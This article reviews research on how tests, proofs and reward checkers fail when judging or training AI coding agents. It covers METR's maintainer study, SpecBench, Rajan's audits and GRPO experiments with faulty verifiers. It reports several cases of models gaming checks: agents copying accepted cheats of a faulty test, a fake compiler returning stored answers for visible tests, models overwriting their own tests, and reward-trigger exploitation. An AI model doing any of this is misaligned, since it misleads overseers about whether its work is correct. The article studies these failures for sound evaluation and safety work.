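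An accepted cheat could influence an agent by providing a working method and by suggesting that the method is allowed. Vaid found evidence for both. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the approval mattered. Most agents still copied the cheat, so the example mattered too. Agents sometimes cheated without any example. Of 68 agents told only that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this and saw no earlier work.

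Careful review gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better before a cheat was accepted than afterward. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labelled as accepted in the record.

The habit could carry over to a new problem. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. In this experiment, much less of the habit carried over when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes; the rates were then 39% and 32%.

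These results come from programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. They are still relevant to any coding assistant that uses a project's merged patches as examples, because a merge marks the work as accepted whether or not anyone checked it properly. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. A team could also delete a bad patch from the assistant's memory instead of marking it as rejected, but Vaid hasn't yet tested whether removing a cheat stops other agents from copying it.

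## Executable verifiers: what a passing test leaves out

Automated tests avoid several of the problems with human approval. A test suite runs in full on every patch, and flattery and fatigue don't affect the result. But the suite checks only what someone wrote a test for.

Let $f$ be the program, $T$ the set of inputs the tests use, and $P$ the property they check. A pass certifies that

$$P(x, f(x)) \text{ holds for every } x \in T.$$

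The user wants some property $Q$ to hold for every input in $D$, the set of inputs the program will receive in use. A patch can pass the tests and still fail the user because $T$ leaves out important inputs, $P$ leaves out part of $Q$, or $P$ is the wrong property.

### Three gaps in the invoice tests

The tests for the invoice patch could have had any of these gaps. Suppose they compared each exported date with the correct date in Berlin, but used only invoices issued at midday. In winter Berlin is one hour ahead of UTC, so the patch gets the date wrong only for invoices issued in the hour after midnight, and these tests would pass. If the tests used random times of day, each would have a 1 in 24 chance of exposing the bug. Three tests would miss it 88% of the time. A 95% chance of catching it would take 71 random tests, while a programmer who thought of time zones could catch it with one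 test set in that hour.

Now suppose the tests checked only that the day came before the month, not that it was the right day. The faulty patch would then pass on any number of invoices.

A test can also check the wrong thing. If the assistant wrote the tests by running its own patch and recording the dates it produced, a test for an invoice issued at half past midnight would require the previous day's date, so it would accept the faulty patch and reject a correct one. The faulty test in Vaid's experiments on cheating had the same effect. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes real cases from public code projects, including tests of behaviour unrelated to the stated task and tests that required a typo in the output.

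A computer can easily generate more test inputs, but noticing a missing or wrong requirement usually takes someone who knows what the work is for.

### What maintainers reject

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. A model gets the description of an issue and the code from before the fix. Its patch has to pass tests that the original code failed, as well as tests that check that it hasn't broken anything else.

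In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined whether project maintainers would merge patches that pass the SWE-bench tests. Four active maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the tests. The patches came from five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

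The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. Some of their rejections therefore reflect personal judgement or changing standards. To allow for this, METR divided every merge rate by 0.68, so a merge rate of 34% becomes 50%. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as inconsistent about AI patches as about human ones.

After the adjustment, merge rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, compared with about 35 points without it. METR's figures imply that the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests and 68% of the human ones.

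METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, The Decoder reports, this was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers, though these estimates are less stable than the merge rates.

Maintainers rejected each patch mainly because it didn't solve the issue, broke other code, or was poorly written. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would once have failed the tests now passed and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, while GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

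A patch that passes the tests without solving the issue is a false positive whatever the objective. A patch that solves the issue with poor code is harder to classify. The tests are sufficient if the objective is a working fix, but they leave out a requirement if the project needs code it can maintain for years.

The models were at an important disadvantage because they got a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks that feedback and better prompting could fix many of the problems. However, METR also favoured the models by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The setting was somewhat artificial too, since the maintainers reviewed old issues without their projects' usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the human patches.

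The newest models in the study date from the second half of 2025, and METR's *Notes* listed no repeat with later models as of mid-November 2026. The closest thing to a follow-up is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote the benchmark's 150 tasks and specified what a patch would need before they would merge it. A patch that misses any essential requirement scores zero, and one that meets them all earns points for quality. The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

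These scores don't show whether the gap METR found has narrowed. Cognition chose difficult tasks, the score isn't a merge rate, and stronger models have come out since. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has moved to version 2.0.

One task shows why maintainers and tests can disagree. It was to add a function that would print all of a program's warnings. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and the rest the old way. The output was the same either way, so no test of the output could have found a fault. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line of a multi-line warning would go to the new place.

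### Features that work only separately

The patches in METR's sample of human work changed about 17 lines on average. Tests can miss much more on larger programs. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built 30 systems from written specifications. The reference versions ranged from about 1,500 lines for a parser for a common data format to about 110,000 for an operating system kernel.

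The agents could run a set of visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests then checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests covered joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test might need all three in one query. The specification required these combinations, and the reference version passed both sets of tests. The measure of interest is the gap

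$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}},$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests passed.

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. One database passed all of them but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't handle columns from a join. The 90th percentile of $\Delta$, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates, rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length was only a rough guide to the gap, though, with an $R^2$ of 0.21.

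The number of feature pairs helps to explain the trend. A program with $n$ features needs $n$ tests to check each one alone, but it has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. That is 45 pairs for 10 features and 4,950 for 100, not counting combinations of three or more.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too strong. Combining features is harder than implementing them one by one, so an honest programmer who ran out of time could leave a gap too. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that features failing to work together were much more common.

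The clearest exploit was a "compiler" that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers instead of compiling them. It scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones. The search procedure discarded the real compiler because it kept only the candidate with the best visible score.

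Adding visible tests for combinations reduced the database's gap from 35 points to 9, but the C compiler's gap grew by 25 points. More tests can help an agent that is able to build the right thing but lacks the information, though they help less when the agent can't make the parts work together.

Even a large test suite can leave out a whole requirement. Under human supervision, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler against a standard collection of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passes all of them but scored 83.3% on SpecBench's hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues trace nearly all of the shortfall to invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The standard collection tests whether valid programs run correctly, so the developers could have added thousands more such tests without finding this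 fault.

A pass also doesn't show how an agent arrived at its answer. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine recent coding models 20 problems chosen for their difficulty. Nearly all the models at some point tried to find an existing solution instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest problems. A copied fix may be correct, but it is poor evidence that the model could fix a bug nobody has fixed before.

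### How many accepted patches are wrong?

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) is the best audit of tests used for training. In one part, Rajan measured what the tests would allow by having a model write patches meant to pass them without solving the issue, then running each passing patch alongside the correct fix to see whether they behaved differently.

On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix for 22.4% of tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 57.8%. The tests were the same for both models, so the result depends on the model attacking the tests as well as on the tests themselves. Both models could see the beginning of the correct fix. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's figure fell to 32.0%. Not every difference in behaviour is a mistake. Counting only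 patches that behaved differently on a case the issue mentions, Sonnet 5.5's figure was 21.8% when it could see part of the fix and 10.2% when it couldn't.

Another part of the audit covers patches from the training data of an open coding model, which was trained on records of agents' work, filtered to keep only runs whose patches passed the tests. Rajan checked 873 of these patches, all of whose text differed from the reference fix. On cases described in the issue, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of results, but a model reviewing the evidence judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong. One had removed security checks from a login service. In similar audits, 5.4% of the patches checked from a second training set were judged wrong, and 2.3% of those from a newer set. No person checked these verdicts, although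 a second model reviewed the first set, agreed with most of the "wrong" verdicts and flagged more patches.

The 6.9% is the share of accepted patches that are wrong, so it depends on how often the agent is right as well as on the tests' false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong patches they accept. Suppose the tests accept every good patch. If the agent wrote 500 good patches and 500 bad ones, a 6.9% share would mean the tests accepted 37 bad ones, a false-positive rate of 7%. If it wrote 900 good and 100 bad, the same share would mean they accepted 67 bad ones, a rate of 67%. Distinguishing these cases requires the rejected patches, which the developers had discarded.

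The estimated error rate among passing patches also depends heavily on what counts as an error. On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, Rajan confirmed errors in 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) from five leading models. This is a lower bound, because Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it behaved differently on a stated requirement and several model reviews agreed that this was an error. TestJack, another audit that Rajan cites, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark, using different models and attempts. It generates new tests for requirements that a patch may violate and keeps those that the reference solution passes. The true error rate for a given purpose could be far from both figures.

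Graders for scientific tasks were more reliable. An agent instructed to get past the graders of 61 such tasks failed on every one. Rajan then corrupted the correct outputs for 40 tasks, and 5 graders accepted results that were clearly wrong. One of them checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks to a table that was missing other results.

### Tests that reject correct work

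Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems.

The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular implementation. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the problem's description, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. For example, one human fix dealt with three separate issues and its tests covered all three, but the description given to the model included only one.

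OpenAI looked only at problems that o3 kept failing, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. METR had found a much lower rate. Maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected acceptable work, but the sample was small and wasn't limited to problems that a model kept failing. The Qwen Team also found that tasks a model never solved were much more likely to be badly specified. When a model keeps failing a problem, the cause may therefore be the test as much as the model.

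An overly strict test can fail a model that solves the problem in its own way, but a model that remembers the original fix can still pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case, its reasoning included details from the project's release notes, which introduced the exact parameter that the tests required.

OpenAI switched to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and five months later withdrew its recommendation of that one too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published by OpenAI, estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict and others too lenient, so a higher score could result from better work, memorization or gaps in the tests.

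Answer checkers for mathematics and science can also reject correct answers. A checker that compares text will reject "1/2" if the stored answer is "0.5". A more flexible checker can treat the two as equal, but it will still reject a correct answer if the stored one is wrong, as it was for some of the physics questions that Ansari and colleagues examined.

Making tests stricter can easily replace one error, passing wrong patches, with another, failing correct ones. Rajan had a model write extra tests to block the wrong patches, and 61.9% of those that gave a clear result failed the correct fix. Some of these tests contained ordinary bugs, and others asserted the opposite of what the code was supposed to do. When a model judged that a new test would block a wrong patch, it was right in only 31 of the 61 cases that Rajan could check by running the test.

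The remedy is to run each new test on a correct solution, which should pass, and on a known wrong one, which should fail. Cognition does something similar for FrontierCode. Its task authors try to write a lazy solution that passes and a valid but unusual one that fails, and they change the grading if either attempt succeeds. Cognition also uses a model to adapt the tests to the names in each patch. This prevents naming problems like `get_annotation`, but the verdict then depends partly on that model.

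These checks require a known correct solution. Benchmarks include one, but an assistant fixing a new bug in a company's invoice export doesn't have one.

### What a formal proof settles

A formal proof can solve the problem of testing too few inputs by covering every input. Someone states a theorem about the program, such as "for every invoice, the output contains a valid date", in a precise formal language. A person or a model then writes a proof, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well because the checker will reject any invalid proof and the model can try again. The checker is much easier to trust than the model because it is a small program.

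The guarantee depends on running the checker properly. In one benchmark task that Rajan examined, the grader accepted a proof from a submission that had disabled part of the checking.

Proof has been too expensive for most software. Kleppmann predicts that AI will change this, and would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review it.

Suppose a model proved that an image viewer can't crash with a memory error on any file up to a set size. Memory errors are a common source of security holes, and ordinary testing couldn't rule them out for so many files. But the theorem covers only memory errors, and only on files up to that size, so a viewer that showed every image upside down could still satisfy it.

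The same is true of more ambitious proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, a C compiler from 2005, among the field's landmarks. CompCert's central theorem states, roughly, that every compiled program the compiler produces behaves as the original code says it should. This is a far stronger guarantee than passing 900 tests, but a compiler that refused to compile anything would also satisfy the theorem, because it would never produce a program that behaved wrongly.

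In the invoice case, the assistant could have proved that the exported date equals the UTC date of issue for every possible invoice. The proof would be valid, but customers would still get the wrong dates. If the assistant writes both the theorem and the code, its mistaken assumption about time zones can end up in both.

A proof does make such a mistake easier to find. A colleague checking the patch would have to follow the code and think of an invoice issued just after midnight. With the theorem, they would only need to read one sentence containing "UTC" and know that the company's customers expect Berlin time.

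## Training against a checker that makes mistakes

A test suite that passes a faulty patch does limited harm if a developer uses the result only to decide whether to merge that patch. If the developer also trains the assistant on the suite's results, the mistake can affect patches the assistant writes later. The harm varies widely. In one experiment, training with a checker that reversed its verdicts on a fifth of the groups of answers it scored made almost no measurable difference. In another, training with a checker that made few mistakes at the start reduced a model's accuracy to less than 1%.

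### How a round of training works

Group Relative Policy Optimization makes answers that score above their group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. The updated model then writes new answers for the next round.

A model trained this way learns only from differences within a group, so it can't learn to solve a problem it never gets right. According to the analysis in *Rate or Fate?*, a model learns fastest from problems it solves about half the time.

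Now suppose the checker makes random errors. The difference in average reward between right and wrong answers is then Youden's J. The algorithm divides this by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, so right answers have a higher average advantage than wrong ones by

$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q\,(1-q)},$$

where $q$ is the share of answers that the checker approves.

In the earlier example, a test suite passes 90% of good patches and 30% of bad ones. If half the patches are good, the suite passes 60% of all patches, $\sigma$ is 0.49, and the gap in advantage between good and bad patches is 0.6/0.49, or about 1.2. With a perfect checker, the gap would be 1/0.5 = 2. The errors therefore leave the direction of training unchanged but reduce its strength to about 60% of what a perfect checker would give.

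*Rate or Fate?* also reports an experiment in which a small model trained on Python problems with artificially corrupted verdicts. The model's accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. By the paper's estimate, training takes roughly twice as many steps to reach the same point when J is 0.5.

That estimate is too optimistic for the end of training. Once nearly all answers are right, a perfect checker rejects only the few wrong ones, while a checker that also rejects 10% of right answers is rejecting mostly right answers. In the idealised analysis, the error rate after $t$ steps eventually falls like $1/t^2$ with a perfect checker, but only like $1/t$ with one that rejects some right answers. Late in training, cutting the error rate to a hundredth would then multiply the total number of steps by about 10 with the perfect checker and by about 100 with the imperfect one.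 A developer with a fixed training budget can therefore end up with a worse model by using the imperfect checker, even if unlimited training would have closed the gap.

The two kinds of error also do different amounts of harm. Gupta and Joshi report that in the Python experiment, with J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean verdicts.

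The formula suggests one reason. Suppose 80% of answers are wrong. A checker that approves 60% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones has a J of 0.3, and the gap in advantage is 0.63. If it instead approves 10% of wrong answers and rejects 60% of right ones, J is still 0.3 but the gap is 0.82. When most answers are wrong, approving many of them adds more noise than rejecting many right answers, because there are fewer right answers to reject. When most answers are right, rejecting many of them adds more noise.

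### Flipping a whole group or a single answer

Suppose the checker sometimes reverses its verdicts on a whole group. Each reward $r_i$ becomes $1 - r_i$ and the group's average changes in the same way, so every answer that was above the average is now below it by the same amount. The standard deviation stays the same, so every advantage $A_i$ becomes $-A_i$. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is

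$$(1-p)\,A_i + p\,(-A_i) = (1-2p)\,A_i.$$

At $p = 0.2$ the signal keeps 60% of its strength, at 0.3 it keeps 40%, and at 0.5 it keeps none. This agrees with the more general result, because both error rates equal $p$, so J is $1 - 2p$.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested this on Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, and flipped the results for a random share of the groups. They scored the model by running the real tests on its answers to 90 other problems. When no training results were flipped, its answers passed about 89% of the tests late in training. The table shows how flipping changed that score, in percentage points.

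| Groups flipped | Change in score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

The losses are small up to 30%, but the intervals are wide enough to allow a true loss of almost 3 points at 20%. They cover variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, so results on other problems could differ more. (Other papers often give 15% as the tolerable rate, which comes from an earlier version of this one.)

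The reward also included a penalty of 0.25 for answers without a block of code, which the researchers never flipped. The untrained model often ran out of space before it reached the code, so some of its improvement from about 49% to 89% probably came from learning to finish its answers. The experiment doesn't show how much came from that and how much came from learning to program better.

Flipping the checker's verdicts on single answers did more damage than flipping them for whole groups of answers. When Plesner and colleagues independently flipped 10% of single verdicts, Qwen3 8B's final score was 86.3%, compared with 88.3% when they flipped 10% of whole groups and 88.4% when they flipped none. GLM4 9B scored 83.5% with single flips, 89.5% with group flips and 88.4% with none. Most of the single-flip results come from only one or two training runs.

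Group size helps to explain the difference. The model wrote a group of 16 answers to each problem. Flipping the verdicts on 10% of groups leaves the other 90% untouched, while flipping 10% of individual verdicts leaves only $0.9^{16}$, or about 19%, of groups untouched. Individual flips can also create a training signal where there should be none. If all 16 answers are wrong, flipping the whole group gives them all the same reward, so their advantages stay at zero. If the checker wrongly passes just one of them, that answer gets an advantage of nearly 4. These errors tend to cancel over many groups, since any wrong answer is equally likely to benefit, but they make training noisier.

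The factor of $1 - 2p$ describes the average push on the weights, not the speed of learning. Training software usually rescales each push according to the size of recent ones, and the algorithm limits how far a single round can move the model. Halving the average push may therefore reduce progress by less than half.

Real checkers' errors do seem to cluster within groups. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, had a small model write eight answers to each of about 25,000 mathematics problems and scored them with ordinary answer checkers. The correlation between errors within a group was 0.53. At that level, eight verdicts contain about as much independent information as

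$$\frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

verdicts. Answers to the same problem tend to take the same form, so a checker that can't read fractions may reject all eight of them. The clustering was strong for fractions and square roots and almost absent for answers with units. Some of it may only reflect that the checkers make more errors on some problems than on others, which Xin didn't separate out.

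Flipping whole groups of verdicts did little harm, but Plesner and colleagues picked the groups again each time the model met a problem, so a verdict that was wrong once was probably right the next time. A checker that can't read fractions will reject them every time, and Plesner and colleagues say that their experiments don't cover persistent errors of this kind.

### When a model can learn to trigger the error

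Egashira and colleagues studied persistent errors. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the right answer, and added one deliberate fault at a time to the checker. The table shows how often each trained model answered new sums correctly. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got 20.6% of them right and OLMo3-7B got 16.2%.

| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
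|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Approves a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Approves answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Approves any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Approves any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

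The results for random errors fit the theory fairly well, although OLMo lost more than 13 points within the 500 training steps when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic false positives harmed both models far more than random errors did.

"Certainly" and "python" had such different effects because each word went with a different way of answering. A model that learned to begin with "Certainly!" went on to solve the sum step by step, usually correctly, while a model that learned to include "python" wrote a few lines of code and then made up the output, which was almost always wrong.

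In both cases training stalls once every answer contains the word, because the checker then approves the whole group and every advantage is zero. The model's accuracy stays at whatever level it gets by answering that way. The result is a plateau for "Certainly" and a collapse for "python".

A positive J doesn't prevent this. Suppose that at the start 20% of a model's answers are right, 30% are wrong but contain "python", and 50% are wrong and don't. The checker approves all the right answers and 37.5% of the wrong ones, so J is 0.625, and the theory for random errors predicts steady improvement. But right answers and wrong answers containing "python" earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the right ones. It only makes the remaining 50% rarer. *Rate or Fate?* analyses what happens when several kinds of answer earn full reward, and in its idealised setting the kind that is most common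 at the start crowds out the others. Here, the wrong answers containing "python" would crowd out the right ones.

Egashira and colleagues use two quantities to explain which triggers do harm. One is how often the model produces the trigger before training. The other is the trigger's *conditional advantage*,

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of answers containing the trigger $t$, and $A^*(y)$ is the advantage that answer $y$ would get from a perfect checker. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be better than the others in their group.

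They tested this by training OLMo separately with each of 51 three-word phrases as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern.

| Phrase the checker rewards | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

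"Reason step by" appears in the model's instructions, which the model learned to repeat instead of answering. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but was half as common, and the model stopped using it as it learned to solve the sums. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage became more common along with the correct answers they accompanied, and then training stalled.

Other results support this explanation. A model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so rewarding the word had no effect on it. When the checker rewarded "python" only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it, presumably because a right answer now earned twice as much on average as the word did.

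False negatives were surprisingly harmless, even when extreme. In one test the checker rejected every right answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums. OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. A model can avoid false negatives by changing something irrelevant to correctness, as long as it sometimes produces an answer that the checker accepts. If a checker rejected every answer to a class of problems, the model would learn nothing about them.

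Occasional access to a perfect checker helped. Using it at every tenth step was mostly enough for learning to be delayed instead of reaching a plateau, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. The trigger usually remained in the answers. Once every answer contained it, the faulty checker approved them all, so the model learned only from the perfect checker.

The same pattern appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model, but these were invented faults in a simple arithmetic task. Real checkers may have several faults at once, and their triggers may be much harder to find than a single word.

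### A weak test suite from a real benchmark

Rajan's audit of training tests did not show what happens when a model trains on test suites with natural gaps. Zhang (2026) ran that experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, and set the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before collecting the data.

Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 short Python tasks under two conditions, with five runs of 400 steps in each. Programs earned a reward for passing the benchmark's original tests, about three per task, in one condition, and a separate set of about 105 tests per task in the other. Zhang then used the larger set to score the models from both conditions on 292 tasks that neither had trained on.

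The model trained on the weak suite collected 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the model trained on the strong suite. On the new tasks, the model trained on the strong suite was 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to treat a gap of less than 1.5 points as acceptably small. Training on the weak suite therefore made the model look considerably better than it was, but probably did little harm to its performance on new tasks.

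The result is less reassuring because both versions improved by only about 2 points on the new tasks. A true loss of 0.74 points would be more than a third of that gain.

During training, the weak suite rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the stronger tests. Zhang classified all of them using written rules and found that 47.57% were truly wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. Two other models gave shares of 45% and 63%.

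In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the weak suite, every program rewarded for passing failed the stronger tests. Yet the share of rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests hardly changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. Untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. Zhang concludes that the weak suite rewarded mistakes the model was already making but didn't lead it to make more.

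This doesn't contradict Egashira and colleagues, because a model that had learned their trigger, writing "python", could collect the reward on every problem. The gaps in Zhang's test suites were specific to particular tasks. If the tests for one task never try an empty list, a program that crashes on empty lists passes, but the same mistake may fail on another task. No single habit could exploit all the gaps, and on the task that produced the most persistent errors, the 55 programs confirmed as wrong were all different.

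Egashira and colleagues also found that some systematic false positives were hard to exploit. When their checker approved any answer within a certain length range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30%, and training usually just slowed down.

Zhang's models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In a follow-up with 800 steps, the share of false positives didn't grow in two other models either, but only one of those tests was sensitive enough to make that result convincing. A more capable model might find a trick that works across tasks, such as recognising the visible tests and returning stored answers, as the fake compiler in SpecBench did. Longer programs also leave more room for faults that the tests miss.

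Zhang also tested a low-effort way to find weak test suites before training. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang counted how many of those that passed the weak tests failed the strong ones. This predicted where false positives would appear during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the flagged tasks, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of the false positives. But the method needs a stronger set of tests to compare against, which most projects don't have.

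### Does the pattern of errors matter more than the rate?

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than how often they occur. The best evidence is still the controlled comparison by Egashira and colleagues. Training was only delayed when the checker rejected almost every right answer at the start, but it collapsed when the checker rewarded one word. In another of their tests, the checker approved answers that were slightly too high but not ones slightly too low. This checker made fewer errors at the start than one that approved both, yet the models trained with it did worse, perhaps because it taught them to overestimate.

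Several results in the review complicate the claim. The rate of random errors matters a great deal. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, the loss grew from 2 points to more than 8 when the share of flipped groups rose from 30% to 40%. In a study of mathematics training that Gupta and Joshi describe, one model lost only about 4 points when the researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, but a Llama model collapsed at 30%. J is still 0.4 at a 30% error rate, so the theory predicts only slower learning.

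The error rate also matters for some systematic errors. In another study, researchers replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. The model couldn't learn a general habit that exploited these errors, but its average loss on five mathematics benchmarks grew steadily, from 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

The finding that exploitable errors do the most harm is also true almost by definition if researchers call an error exploitable because a model exploited it. Developers can avoid this problem by using conditional advantage and initial frequency, which they can measure before training, but the main test of predictions based on these measures used one model on one arithmetic task. Whether a model exploits an error also depends on the model. When eight models trained in a setting where they could overwrite their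 own tests, only two learned to do it.

More precisely, the structure of an error determines how its rate will change. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded answers close to the right one, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps, which brought J close to zero. Measuring the checker once before training would have missed this rise, but measuring it repeatedly on the model's latest answers would have revealed it. Those repeated measurements require a better checker.

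The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and some Qwen models improve even when their rewards are random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones, although random rewards have a J of zero and a model should learn nothing from them. Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards gained little or got worse.

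Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that the Qwen model had seen the benchmark before. When given 60% of each problem's text, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Some of the apparent tolerance for bad rewards may therefore be specific to these models and benchmarks.

### What carries over to human feedback

The same mathematics applies when a developer turns users' acceptance into a reward, so J still scales the difference between good and bad outputs. In the earlier example, where 70% of outputs were correct and users kept 84.5%, J was 0.35. That makes $\sigma$ 0.36 and the gap in advantage 0.97, compared with 2.18 for a perfect signal. If users' errors were random, training would still move in the right direction, but a little under half as strongly as with a perfect signal.

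However, users' errors are rarely random. Users miss some kinds of flaw more often than others, and they like being agreed with. The closest parallel to the keyword experiments is Meta's chatbot, where "bye" spread through training much as "Certainly" did. The effect of flattery on approval ratings probably works the same way. In both cases, a developer could estimate the two quantities in advance by checking how often the model already says goodbye or flatters people, and whether careful reviewers rate those answers better or worse than its others.

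The models in the arithmetic experiments ignored "python" when it earned a reward only half the time, but this probably doesn't carry over to human feedback. Saying goodbye rarely earned a heart, and Meta's chatbot still learned to do it. In arithmetic, a right answer reliably earned the full reward, so models did better by answering correctly than by using a weak trigger. Hearts are rare for every kind of message, so a behavior that earns them only slightly more often can be the best option available. This suggests that weak biases may be more dangerous in human feedback than in automatic checking, but none of these studies tested that.

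User reactions are also hard to use in training that compares several answers to the same request. A test suite can score 16 such answers, but a user normally sees only one. A developer who compares reactions to different requests instead can't separate the quality of the answers from how hard the tasks were and how strict the users were. Meta's model for predicting hearts avoids this because it can score any number of answers to the same request, but its predictions add their own errors.

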